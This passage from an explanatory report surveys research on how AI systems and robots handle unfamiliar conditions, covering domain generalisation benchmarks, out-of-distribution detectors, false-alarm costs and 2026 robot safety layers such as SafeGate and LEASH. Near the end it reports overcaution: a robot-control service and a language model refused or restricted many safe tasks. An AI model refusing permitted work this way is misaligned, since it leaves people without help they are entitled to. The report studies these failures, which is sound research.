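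The robot can judge whether a landing is blocked from either a lamp or a depth sensor. Assume that half of all landings are blocked and that each signal is wrong equally often in both directions. When the lamp is off, the odds that the landing is blocked are 99 to 1 in building 1, where the lamp is wrong 1% of the time, and 19 to 1 in building 2, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The best classifier for the lamp therefore differs between the buildings. The depth sensor is wrong 8% of the time in both buildings, so the odds that its signal is right are 11.5 to 1 in each, and a strong enough penalty steers the network towards it.

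Worst-group training, or group DRO, gives each environment a weight. The algorithm measures the error in each environment, raises the weights of those with larger errors, updates the network using the new weights and repeats. If a robot keeps falling on spiral stairs, the weight on spiral stairs keeps rising until another environment has the largest error.

By 2020, researchers were publishing many such methods every year, but they used different datasets and tuned their methods in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training under identical conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same things. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this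 for every environment. Each time, they tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. In the coloured digits dataset, colour predicts the answer, but in opposite directions in different environments.

| Method | All seven datasets, tuned on familiar environments | Coloured digits, tuned on familiar environments | Coloured digits, tuned on the test environment |
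|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. IRM and group DRO scored slightly lower than ordinary training, almost entirely because of one dataset, DomainNet. On the other six datasets, the averages for ordinary training, IRM and group DRO are within half a point of each other.

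Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on pictures of household and office objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was because of a larger network, more altered copies of the training pictures and careful tuning. They accept that some specialised methods might improve with the same treatment. But a researcher who compared a new method with a carelessly tuned baseline could easily have credited the method with gains that came from tuning.

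The coloured-digit experiment shows why IRM is hard to use even when its assumption holds. A strong penalty makes the network stop relying on colour, which lowers its accuracy in familiar environments. Developers who choose settings by that accuracy will therefore tend to pick a weak penalty and lose the benefit. IRM reached 70.2% only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled examples from the test environment, which someone preparing a robot for its first fire would not have.

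Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the datasets are realistic. They point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply collect and label a few. This is a fair objection, although it applies less to conditions that are dangerous to record.

### Whether later comparisons changed the result

Researchers have continued to report small gains. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) improved on the best earlier results by 0.7 points on one DomainBed dataset and 1.8 on another, Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

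Differences of this size are hard to trust. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published score of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for IB-ERM, a specialised method, but the researchers got 50.3% when they ran it themselves. Ordinary training scored 49.0% in their run and 46.1% in the benchmark results they cite. That difference of almost three points between teams is larger than the 1.8 points the newer method gained.

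*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests one reason for the disappointing results. Methods such as IRM minimise error and a penalty together, so training may raise the error to lower the penalty, and the extra error carries over to new environments. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only where this does not increase the error on the training data.

Ordinary training has improved too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a better-tuned version, ERM++, outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. The paper also identifies conditions in which pooling all the examples is provably not the best approach, and a system does better if it uses information about which environment it is in. For example, the parcel company and the rescue service want opposite responses to the same fire, so a robot would need to know which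 of them it worked for.

The closest thing to a repeat of the DomainBed study is *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training. At judging the sentiment of recorded speech, the best specialised method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The gap was much larger for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, at 78.2% against 69.9%, but a network trained on the new operating conditions reached 99.9%.

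Dong and colleagues describe the overall gains as marginal, which seems a little harsh given the motor result and gains of about five points on some kitchen videos. Some specialised methods can help considerably, but developers without labelled data from the new conditions have no reliable way to pick the right one. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motors, below ordinary training.

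### Training on pictures from the whole web

Developers can also train on material so varied that it includes most conditions. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures to match images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the closest phrase. It does not need ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

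One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on the standard ImageNet test and 56.0% on ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. The linear relationship they found between ordinary classifiers' scores on the two tests would predict about 50% on ImageNetV2. The same version of CLIP scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do far worse on these drawings.

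But the web contains many drawings, so CLIP may already have trained on pictures much like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They removed duplicates, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web picture that was more similar to the drawing than that picture was. They deleted 8.3 million pictures in total and trained CLIP again on the rest.

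CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8% after the researchers deleted close matches from its training data. An ImageNet classifier with the same score on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%, so the close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the training data could still include less similar drawings, such as drawings of cats when the test contained a drawing of a dog.

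Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and removed drawings altogether. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used these labels to train networks to sort the whole collection. At least 6.4% of the pictures in an earlier cleaned collection, roughly 11 million, were still renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million pictures and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing misplaced pictures from the tests as well.

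| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The proportional loss was about the same whether the model trained on 4 million or 57 million pictures, so collecting more photographs would probably not close the gap. However, a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

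These results correct the optimistic reading of the 2023 experiment, but the experiment still showed that CLIP could recognise drawings with no close match in its training data, provided that it had trained on other drawings. The 2023 paper leaves open the possibility that CLIP combined what it learned from drawings of some objects with what it learned from photographs of others. If so, a network trained on many staircases and many fires might recognise a burning staircase without having seen one, although a robot would also have to choose a suitable response.

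### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot data is much scarcer than pictures, because somebody usually has to operate a robot to collect it. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence tried to compensate by adding other kinds of data to about 400 hours of recordings from two-armed wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. The other data, which included fixed robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web, made up 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training.

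The π0.5 model first writes down the next part of the job, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. The researchers tested it in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each home. They made consistent progress in every home. The score is roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes counts as about 50%. A good average therefore does not mean that the robot usually finished the task.

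In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and testing them in mock homes that were in none of the sets. Every version trained on the same number of different examples, so the amount of data did not vary. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

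This result suggests that about a hundred homes were enough to make a new home almost as easy as a familiar one. But it depended on the other data sources. Performance was much worse when the researchers trained only on data from the wheeled robots, even if that data came from the test homes. Web data made no significant difference to the housework scores, but it helped the robot follow instructions about kinds of objects missing from its robot data.

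π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The test tasks were also similar to those in training. In simulation, the model did poorly when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. However, researchers usually retrain a model on LIBERO's narrow set of examples before such tests, which may undo some of the benefit of broad data.

More varied data may not be the only way to improve robots' performance in changed conditions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, kept the data and the design of a robot policy fixed and changed only what the policy learned to predict. During training, the network predicted a compact description of an image of the near future instead of generating the image itself. The policy's success rate on a sample of LIBERO-Plus's altered tasks rose from 65.3% to 80.0%.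 That is a large gain, but it was measured in a simulator and is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in an unfamiliar real kitchen.

### Whether enough breadth makes novelty rare

Randomised simulators, web pictures and data from a hundred homes all widen the range of conditions in which a system is trained. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a more ambitious method that uses differences between known environments to predict what will hold in unknown ones, but it has not beaten ordinary training in fair comparisons. Researchers have also measured the gains on changes that someone had anticipated. For example, a robot may be tested in a home it has never seen, but the test's designers knew that the home would have a sink and a drawer.

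An optimist could reply that a system with broad enough training will hardly ever encounter anything truly new. The best evidence for this in robotics is the experiment with 104 locations. Small amounts of the right data can also help a lot, as they did for the CoinRun agents and for the small language models that Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained. A huge and varied dataset could therefore include enough examples of many unusual conditions without anyone planning for them.

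A statistical rule devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good also offers some support. It estimates the chance that the next example will be of a new type as roughly the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If a team records the drawer handles in 1,000 kitchens, one type per kitchen, and 50 types appear only once, the next kitchen has about a 5% chance of having a type of handle the team has never recorded. This chance usually falls as the collection grows.

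But the rule works only if the next kitchen comes from the same source as the others. People don't have robots tidy a kitchen during a fire, so 400 hours of housework almost certainly contain no fires. Ten times as many hours might not contain any either, though they would make an unfamiliar drawer handle less likely. Varied training data therefore helps most with ordinary variation and least with conditions that make people stop recording.

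Web data partly fills this gap because it includes many pictures of fires, but they rarely show what a robot should do. Cui and colleagues' training examples paired hazards with suitable responses, but the larger of their two models also became much too cautious in safe situations.

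## Trials of detecting the unfamiliar and falling back to a safe action

A robot that has never practised in a fire could still avoid one if it recognised that the landing looked strange and went back downstairs. It would need a detector that scores how strange each situation is, and a fallback action to take when the score passes a threshold. It would not have to learn how to cross a burning landing, so this approach looks easier than training for every hazard.

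### How detectors score a situation

The simplest detector uses a classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives each category c a number l_c and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_c = exp(l_c) / (exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C))

One detector flags an input when the classifier's largest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the standard baseline. Perception software that can label objects only as steps, walls, people or furniture might give a flame a 40% probability of being furniture and 35% of being a person, and the detector would flag it. But the four probabilities always add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these". The software could also give the flame a 98% probability of being a person, and the detector would not flag it.

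A language model's confidence also helps predict whether its answer is right. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises his team's tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained for chat were badly calibrated, meaning that the probability they assigned to an answer did not match how often such answers were right. Even so, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right, and this relation was stronger in more capable models.

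Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Just before it chooses a label, a network represents a picture x as a list of numbers φ(x), called its features. The detector calculates

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features in category c and Σ describes how widely the features vary around those averages. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category. It gives more weight to differences in directions where the training examples hardly vary. A related method measures the distance to the nearest individual training examples. Both depend on what the network represents. If it learned to tell steps from furniture by shape, its features may barely reflect the colour of a flame.

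Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting values, and flag inputs on which the networks disagree. Disagreement is more likely on unfamiliar inputs because the training data does not fully determine how the networks respond to them. The method fails if all the networks have learned the same shortcut and so agree on the wrong answer.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single robot. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the movements a policy plans are consistent with those it planned a moment earlier. A stalled robot's plans can also be consistent, so Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing.

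Foundation models can also compare a picture with words for things outside the classifier's categories. A method called NegLabel measures the picture's similarity to the category names and to a list of other names, then flags the picture if the category names account for too little of the total similarity. The result depends on which other names are on the list.

### Novelty that resembles the training data

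Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. More than half show something closely related to the original label, such as a different breed of animal.

Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it missed. With the most accurate classifier in the study, the best of 21 detectors for each collection missed 1.2% of photographs of plants, 16.9% of NINCO (an older collection that its makers had checked for mistakes) and 65.0% of the new look-alikes. These miss rates are slightly too low, because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results.

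The researchers also tested eight vision-language models. Without a list of names beyond the familiar categories, the best detector for each model missed 77.8% of the look-alikes on average. Adding 5,000 words from a general lexicon reduced this to 74.6%, and asking a language model for 20 look-alikes of every ImageNet category reduced it to 58.6%. Supplying the correct names of the unfamiliar things reduced it to 13.8%. The models could mostly tell look-alikes apart, such as a barb from a ray, when they were given the right names, so this kind of detector still relies on someone anticipating which look-alikes it will meet.

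Familiar things in unfamiliar conditions are also hard to flag. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on aerial photographs and tested them on the same kinds of scene from other collections. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six detectors that scored one picture at a time had AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that compared a batch of 16 to 64 pictures with the training data generally did better, but a drone needs time to collect a batch, so these methods suit lasting changes, such as a move to a new region, better than a single sudden hazard.

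Results from photographs may not carry over to other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that worked without labelled examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Published scores can also be too high. Some developers fit a detector to examples of novelty and test it on further examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that such a detector may learn to recognise that dataset instead of novelty in general. They compared the usual test with one in which the detector had never encountered the dataset:

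| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all the classifier's features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Not fitted to any novelty | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitting made the detector worse at recognising kinds of novelty it had not been fitted to, although the usual test showed a large improvement. The common practice of choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the scores. A company that fitted its robot's detector to smoke and floods could similarly get an excellent score on more smoke and floods but learn little about whether the detector would recognise a gas leak.

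### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector is mostly wrong when novelty is rare. Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel situations but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In a million situations, it would produce these alarms:

| | Situations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct. If each staircase counts as one situation, a robot that stops at every alarm would stop on about one staircase in 20. It would make 526 needless stops for every justified one, so its owner would probably switch the detector off.

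Catching all 100 novel situations would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 normal situations. Developers can reach that rate by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more novel situations, particularly those that resemble normal ones.

A robot's monitor also has many chances to be wrong during one task. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) therefore counts a false alarm whenever a monitor fires at any point in an otherwise successful run. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent checks, 92% of normal runs would contain at least one. Successive checks are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a 5% false-alarm rate per check does not mean that only 5% of runs will have a false alarm.

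At odds of 526 to 1, a robot should stop only if a missed hazard would be more than 526 times as bad as a needless stop, assuming that stopping prevents the damage. If a needless stop delays a parcel robot by one minute, the damage would have to be worse than a delay of almost nine hours. A fire easily meets that standard, but most unfamiliar situations are harmless, such as a new carpet.

### Choosing the fallback

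That calculation also assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a burning staircase or in a live traffic lane. *RESCUE* (2026) tests whether acting on an alarm helps, since a monitor can correctly predict a failure when no available action would prevent it. The test returns a robot to a saved moment and compares interventions by how much effort it would then take to complete the task.

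The right fallback often depends on the hazard. McDonald and Yu, engineers at Boston Dynamics, describe how the company's robot dog, Spot, avoids ladders and glass doors but can step over a wire, or walk through a puddle if there is no way around. Depth cameras alone would not be enough, since a wheeled cart can look like a stable platform in depth data. Spot uses a foundation model that finds objects matching a short description or a few pictures. The robot got stuck when the engineers made its responses too strict, and it could still touch the hazard when they made them too lenient. This approach is workable for hazards that somebody has named, but it leaves open what Spot should do about others.

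A robot could instead ask a person for help, but people can't keep up if too many robots ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. False alarms can cause a backlog even on an ordinary day. If 1,000 robots each climb 100 staircases a day with the detector described above, they will send about 5,000 needless requests and 10 justified ones. If each request takes a minute to answer, answering them all will take more than 80 hours of work a day.

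### Plaut's research on asking for help

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that an agent cannot resolve some situations without help. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop, nothing in its training determines whether it may knock over a vase. Constant supervision would settle such questions but becomes impractical with many machines, so he proposes that agents ask for help when they are uncertain and act cautiously until it arrives. He accepts that this can also fail when there are too many agents per supervisor, and says that in high-stakes settings nobody should deploy agents that people cannot at least partly supervise.

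Plaut's theoretical work starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses once between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other earns 0 forever. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot discover which is which until it is too late. Plaut and his collaborators therefore add a mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks.

They prove that an agent can learn while both its regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Regret is the gap between the total reward the mentor would expect to earn and what the agent expects to earn. This is a strong result for situations with irreparable mistakes. In "Heaven or Hell", the wrong choice reduces total reward by T, so even a constant 1% chance of making it would add 0.01 × T to the regret, which grows as fast as T. The guarantee therefore requires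 the chance of that mistake to shrink towards zero as T grows.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- What the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases.
- The agent can calculate exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic.
- The learning problem is simple enough in a standard technical sense.
- A mentor is always available.

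The need for exact similarity is the most serious limitation for the robot on the stairs. With only a height map, it would never ask for help in a fire. The theorem shows that asking for help can work when a system detects unfamiliar situations, but detection was still unreliable in the experiments above.

Another theorem covers agents without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns a reward of 0. It tries its policy in situations close to the familiar ones and always abstains in very unfamiliar ones. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the reward cannot drop suddenly as conditions become less familiar. A fire breaks both assumptions, because each moment depends on the last and a stair may collapse without warning. A robot halfway up the stairs may also have no action as harmless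 as abstaining.

The experiments are less encouraging than the theorems. Plaut's team tested CoinRun agents that run past the coin, and let them hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level. Agents that used ensembles of networks to decide when to ask for help did no better than agents that decided at random at the start of each level. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than researchers designed these detectors to catch.

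Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance at every step. The random rule works because an agent that has missed the coin tends to stay in the level longer, so it has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If reaching the wall had killed the character, the request would often have come too late.

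His team also tested quitting as a fallback for language models that use software tools. Across 12 models and 144 tasks, detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model gave the scores, and the detailed instructions may have worked partly by drawing attention to safety.

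### Checking commands before a robot acts

In 2026, several teams tested safety layers that sit between a robot and the model controlling it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot starts. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that specifies how to prevent it. It then follows fixed rules to reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, ask a person if important information or a template is missing, and otherwise let the robot proceed.

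On a benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate did better than two rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and two language models working alone:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
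| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

These are rates of accepting commands, so they are not directly comparable with rates of harm or task completion. The benchmark had 100 unsafe commands, and by the rule of three, accepting none of them is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. In a simulator, SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, so the robot caused no harm but completed no tasks. Trials on a physical robot were only qualitative.

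The rule for missing templates is a sensible response to novelty, since SafeGate asks for help with a hazard that its designers did not include. But the language model must first list the hazard. If the model overlooks one, the rules let the robot proceed. The low referral rate for ambiguous commands is a reason for concern, because the benchmark counted asking as the correct response to them.

### Checking every action

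In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a layer that keeps checking during the task. One gate checks the instruction, another checks each proposed action, and a third checks steps that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. A fast model uses the camera images to score the safety of each proposal. If the score is too low, the model controlling the robot has to propose something else. The controlling model also receives the 13 safety rules that the gates use.

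The simulated tests cover 92 tasks, each run three times. Near misses, such as carrying a drink over a laptop, count as harm, and refusing a harmful request counts as safe success.

| Model controlling the arm | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
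| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Each model attempted 13 tasks on a physical robot arm. With LEASH, harmful runs fell from two to none for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from three to none for Claude Opus 5.5, from five to none for GPT-6.1 Sol and from ten to five for Grok 4.7. The four models with no harmful runs each completed 11 tasks safely. With so few runs, a model that caused no harm could still have a true harm rate of about 20%.

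LEASH added less than 2% to the average running time, so a layer of this kind can clearly reduce harm without slowing the system much. The gates' contribution is less clear, because the models in the comparison runs had neither the gates nor the rules. In simulation, the gate for instructions blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

The rules also warn against the mistakes that many of the tests check for, such as putting electrical devices in liquid, ignoring allergies and carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry. The tasks most like a sudden fire are those in which something unexpected happens midway, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. LEASH cut GPT-6.1 Sol's harm rate on these tasks from 8.9% to zero, but Gemini 4 Argon's was 17.8% without it and 20.0% with it.

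### Too much caution and too little

A robot can avoid all harm by doing almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues also tested the Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, on 13 simulated tasks. It caused no harm in 39 runs but completed the task safely in only 28.2% of them. When told of a peanut allergy, it would not even put an empty plate on a placemat. On the physical arm, four of the leading models never managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass a knife to a person, with or without LEASH.

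Most of these tests contain far more danger than ordinary life, which makes false alarms look less disruptive than they would be in everyday use. SafeGate blocked or deferred 6 of 83 safe commands. If 1 command in 1,000 were unsafe, that rate would mean about 72 needless interruptions for every unsafe command it caught. In *EmbodiSafety*, Claude Opus 5.5 restricted almost half of the safe single-image tasks, which would be far more disruptive. Nobody knows how many of the actions LEASH blocked were safe, because the robot never carried them out.

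False alarms matter less when the fallback disrupts the task little. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor to the π0.5 model that estimates whether the robot arm is about to fail, based on recent images and movements. If the risk stays high for four checks in a row, the system adds a short recovery instruction suited to the stage of the task, such as grasping or placing. π0.5 then tries to correct itself and returns to the original instruction.

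When the researchers added noise to the arm's movements and shifted both the object and its destination, the success rate rose from about 71% to 80.2%. On a physical robot, it rose from 82.5% to 88.3% over three tasks with 40 trials each, a gain of seven successes in 120 trials that could be due to chance. Song and colleagues measured only success, so their results don't distinguish a dangerous grasp from one that merely failed.

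Before the rule about four checks in a row was applied, the monitor caught 94.9% of risky moments, 61.1% of its alarms were right, and its overall accuracy was 93.1%. These figures imply that about 11% of the test moments were risky and that the monitor wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If only 1 moment in 10,000 were risky, about 0.1% of its alarms would be right at the same error rates. But a false alarm only makes the arm correct a movement that was already going well, and in undisturbed simulated tasks the success rate was about 94% with or without the monitor.

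This fallback causes little disruption because the arm carries on with its task. It suits a slipped grasp, where trying again is usually right, but a robot on a burning staircase would need to abandon the climb.

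## Why developers trained and tested on familiar cases

The safety layers that researchers tested on robots in 2026 came ten years after Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that uses methods learned in a factory to clean an office. That delay seems to support a complaint that developers concentrated on familiar conditions and neglected unfamiliar ones. One explanation is that early AI systems did little damage when they failed, so developers could do this without serious consequences. This explanation is harder to trace to particular people than the complaint is.

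### Who made the claim

In a 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, wrote that people could not easily see how a trained model reached its answers or divide it into parts that engineers could manage separately. They also had little idea when it would work in a new situation, and its performance could become arbitrarily poor when its inputs differed from its training data. He gave the example of a program that picks out names in text, which was 92% accurate on one dataset but only 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He expected other researchers to agree that these problems existed, but wrote that "very little is being done to address them" compared with research on making AI more capable.

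Amodei took a milder view in the 2016 podcast hosted by Conn. He had found a fair amount of earlier work on how machine-learning systems go wrong, but it was scattered, often specific to one application, and in many cases older than the recent progress in neural networks. He thought too small a share of researchers had been working on such questions a year earlier, but that the share was now rising. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) still wrote that AI research lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage long-tail risks (dangers from rare events).

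Steinhardt thought developers neglected the problem because the field's methods were too immature for engineering trained models, and he stressed that machine-learning researchers were not bad engineers. Neither he nor Amodei attributed the neglect to failures having only minor consequences. In the podcast, the risk researcher Seth Baum suggested that people treated the problem as somebody else's job, as his fellow engineers had when he raised the social effects of their work. Amodei had heard this attitude too, but did not mind it in individuals as long as enough other people in the field did the work.

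In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) came closer to the explanation that developers neglected the problem because little was at stake. They observed that developers had mostly used AI where less seemed to be at stake, such as in ranking newsfeeds, targeting advertisements and recognising speech. But their point was that AI had caused a striking number of accidents even there. The explanation is an inference from their observation, and others fit some of the record better.

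### Tests that came with the data

An in-distribution test takes very little work to make, because its examples come from data that researchers have already collected. Researchers can therefore leave out unfamiliar conditions without ever deciding to. The practice also had theoretical support. Steinhardt noted that researchers knew a model would work if they tested it on the distribution it had trained on, but knew very little that was useful about other cases.

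Developers kept training and testing on familiar cases after researchers had shown the limits of doing so. Six years after Recht and colleagues published their results on newly collected photographs, LIBERO, the most common test for robot arms, still repeated its training tasks almost exactly.

Even a test designed to measure robustness can use conditions close to those in training. Asia Research News' *A stair-climbing robot that catches itself when it falls* describes a controller that learned to stop falls using one robot and one shape of staircase. The researchers then tested it without retraining on robots 10% larger or smaller and on steps of different sizes. It caught 87% of falls on a larger robot and did worse on a smaller, less stable one. They concluded that the controller had learned a general recovery strategy. The results support this for changes of size, but wet steps might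 require a different strategy.

Benchmarks influenced what developers measured, but that doesn't explain why developers kept using them. Harder tests, such as ImageNet-C with its artificially damaged pictures, were often easy to make too. Developers could have made similar tests for their own products if they had seen a reason to.

### Products whose mistakes cost little

In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, the engineer George Pappas says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, but that he would like an error rate of one in a billion in safety-critical systems. Over a billion uses, 97% accuracy means 30 million errors. A company can tolerate that many badly chosen advertisements and retrain the system on what people clicked, but an airline could not accept the same error rate from an autopilot.

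Whether it is worth preparing a product for unfamiliar cases depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose that people will use a product 10 million times, that 1 use in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and that the product fails in all 100 of those cases. Its maker could prepare it to handle all of them for $5 million, or $50,000 per failure prevented.

| Loss from each failure | Loss from all 100 failures | 4% of that loss |
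|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $4 |
| $50,000 | $5 million | $200,000 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $4 million |
| $1.25 million | $125 million | $5 million |

If each failure costs $1, the maker would spend $5 million on preparation to save $100. If each failure costs $1 million, the same preparation would save $100 million and be worth it. But if the maker bears only 4% of that loss and the rest falls on customers, bystanders or insurers, preparing would save it only $4 million, so it is better off doing nothing, even though everyone else then loses $96 million.

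In general, preparation pays for the maker when

N × q × L × s > C

where N is the number of uses, q is the share of them that are unfamiliar, L is the loss from each failure, s is the share of the loss that the maker bears, and C is the cost of preparing. A maker that bears the whole loss breaks even at $50,000 per failure, and one that bears 4% breaks even at $1.25 million. Growth can also change the answer. With a loss of $1 million per failure and a share of 4%, preparation starts to pay at 12.5 million uses.

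So a failure can cause the maker little loss even when it causes other people very large losses. In 2016 it was an open question who should bear those losses. Baum pointed out in the podcast that it is hard to hold a company or its programmers liable for behaviour that none of them intended.

The maker in this example also knows exactly what to prepare for. If the 100 unfamiliar cases came from 30 different hazards, and each hazard cost $5 million to prepare for, the total cost would be $150 million. Even a maker that bore the full $100 million loss would not spend that much to prevent it. It would need a cheaper method that works for many hazards at once, such as reliable detection of unfamiliar situations, which researchers have not yet achieved.

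### Where the low-cost explanation does not fit

Developers can misjudge how much harm a system's mistakes could do. Mistakes in Google's photo app would have seemed minor until it labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, which did serious harm even though the app controlled nothing physical. Amodei blamed the error partly on training data that consisted largely of pictures of white people.

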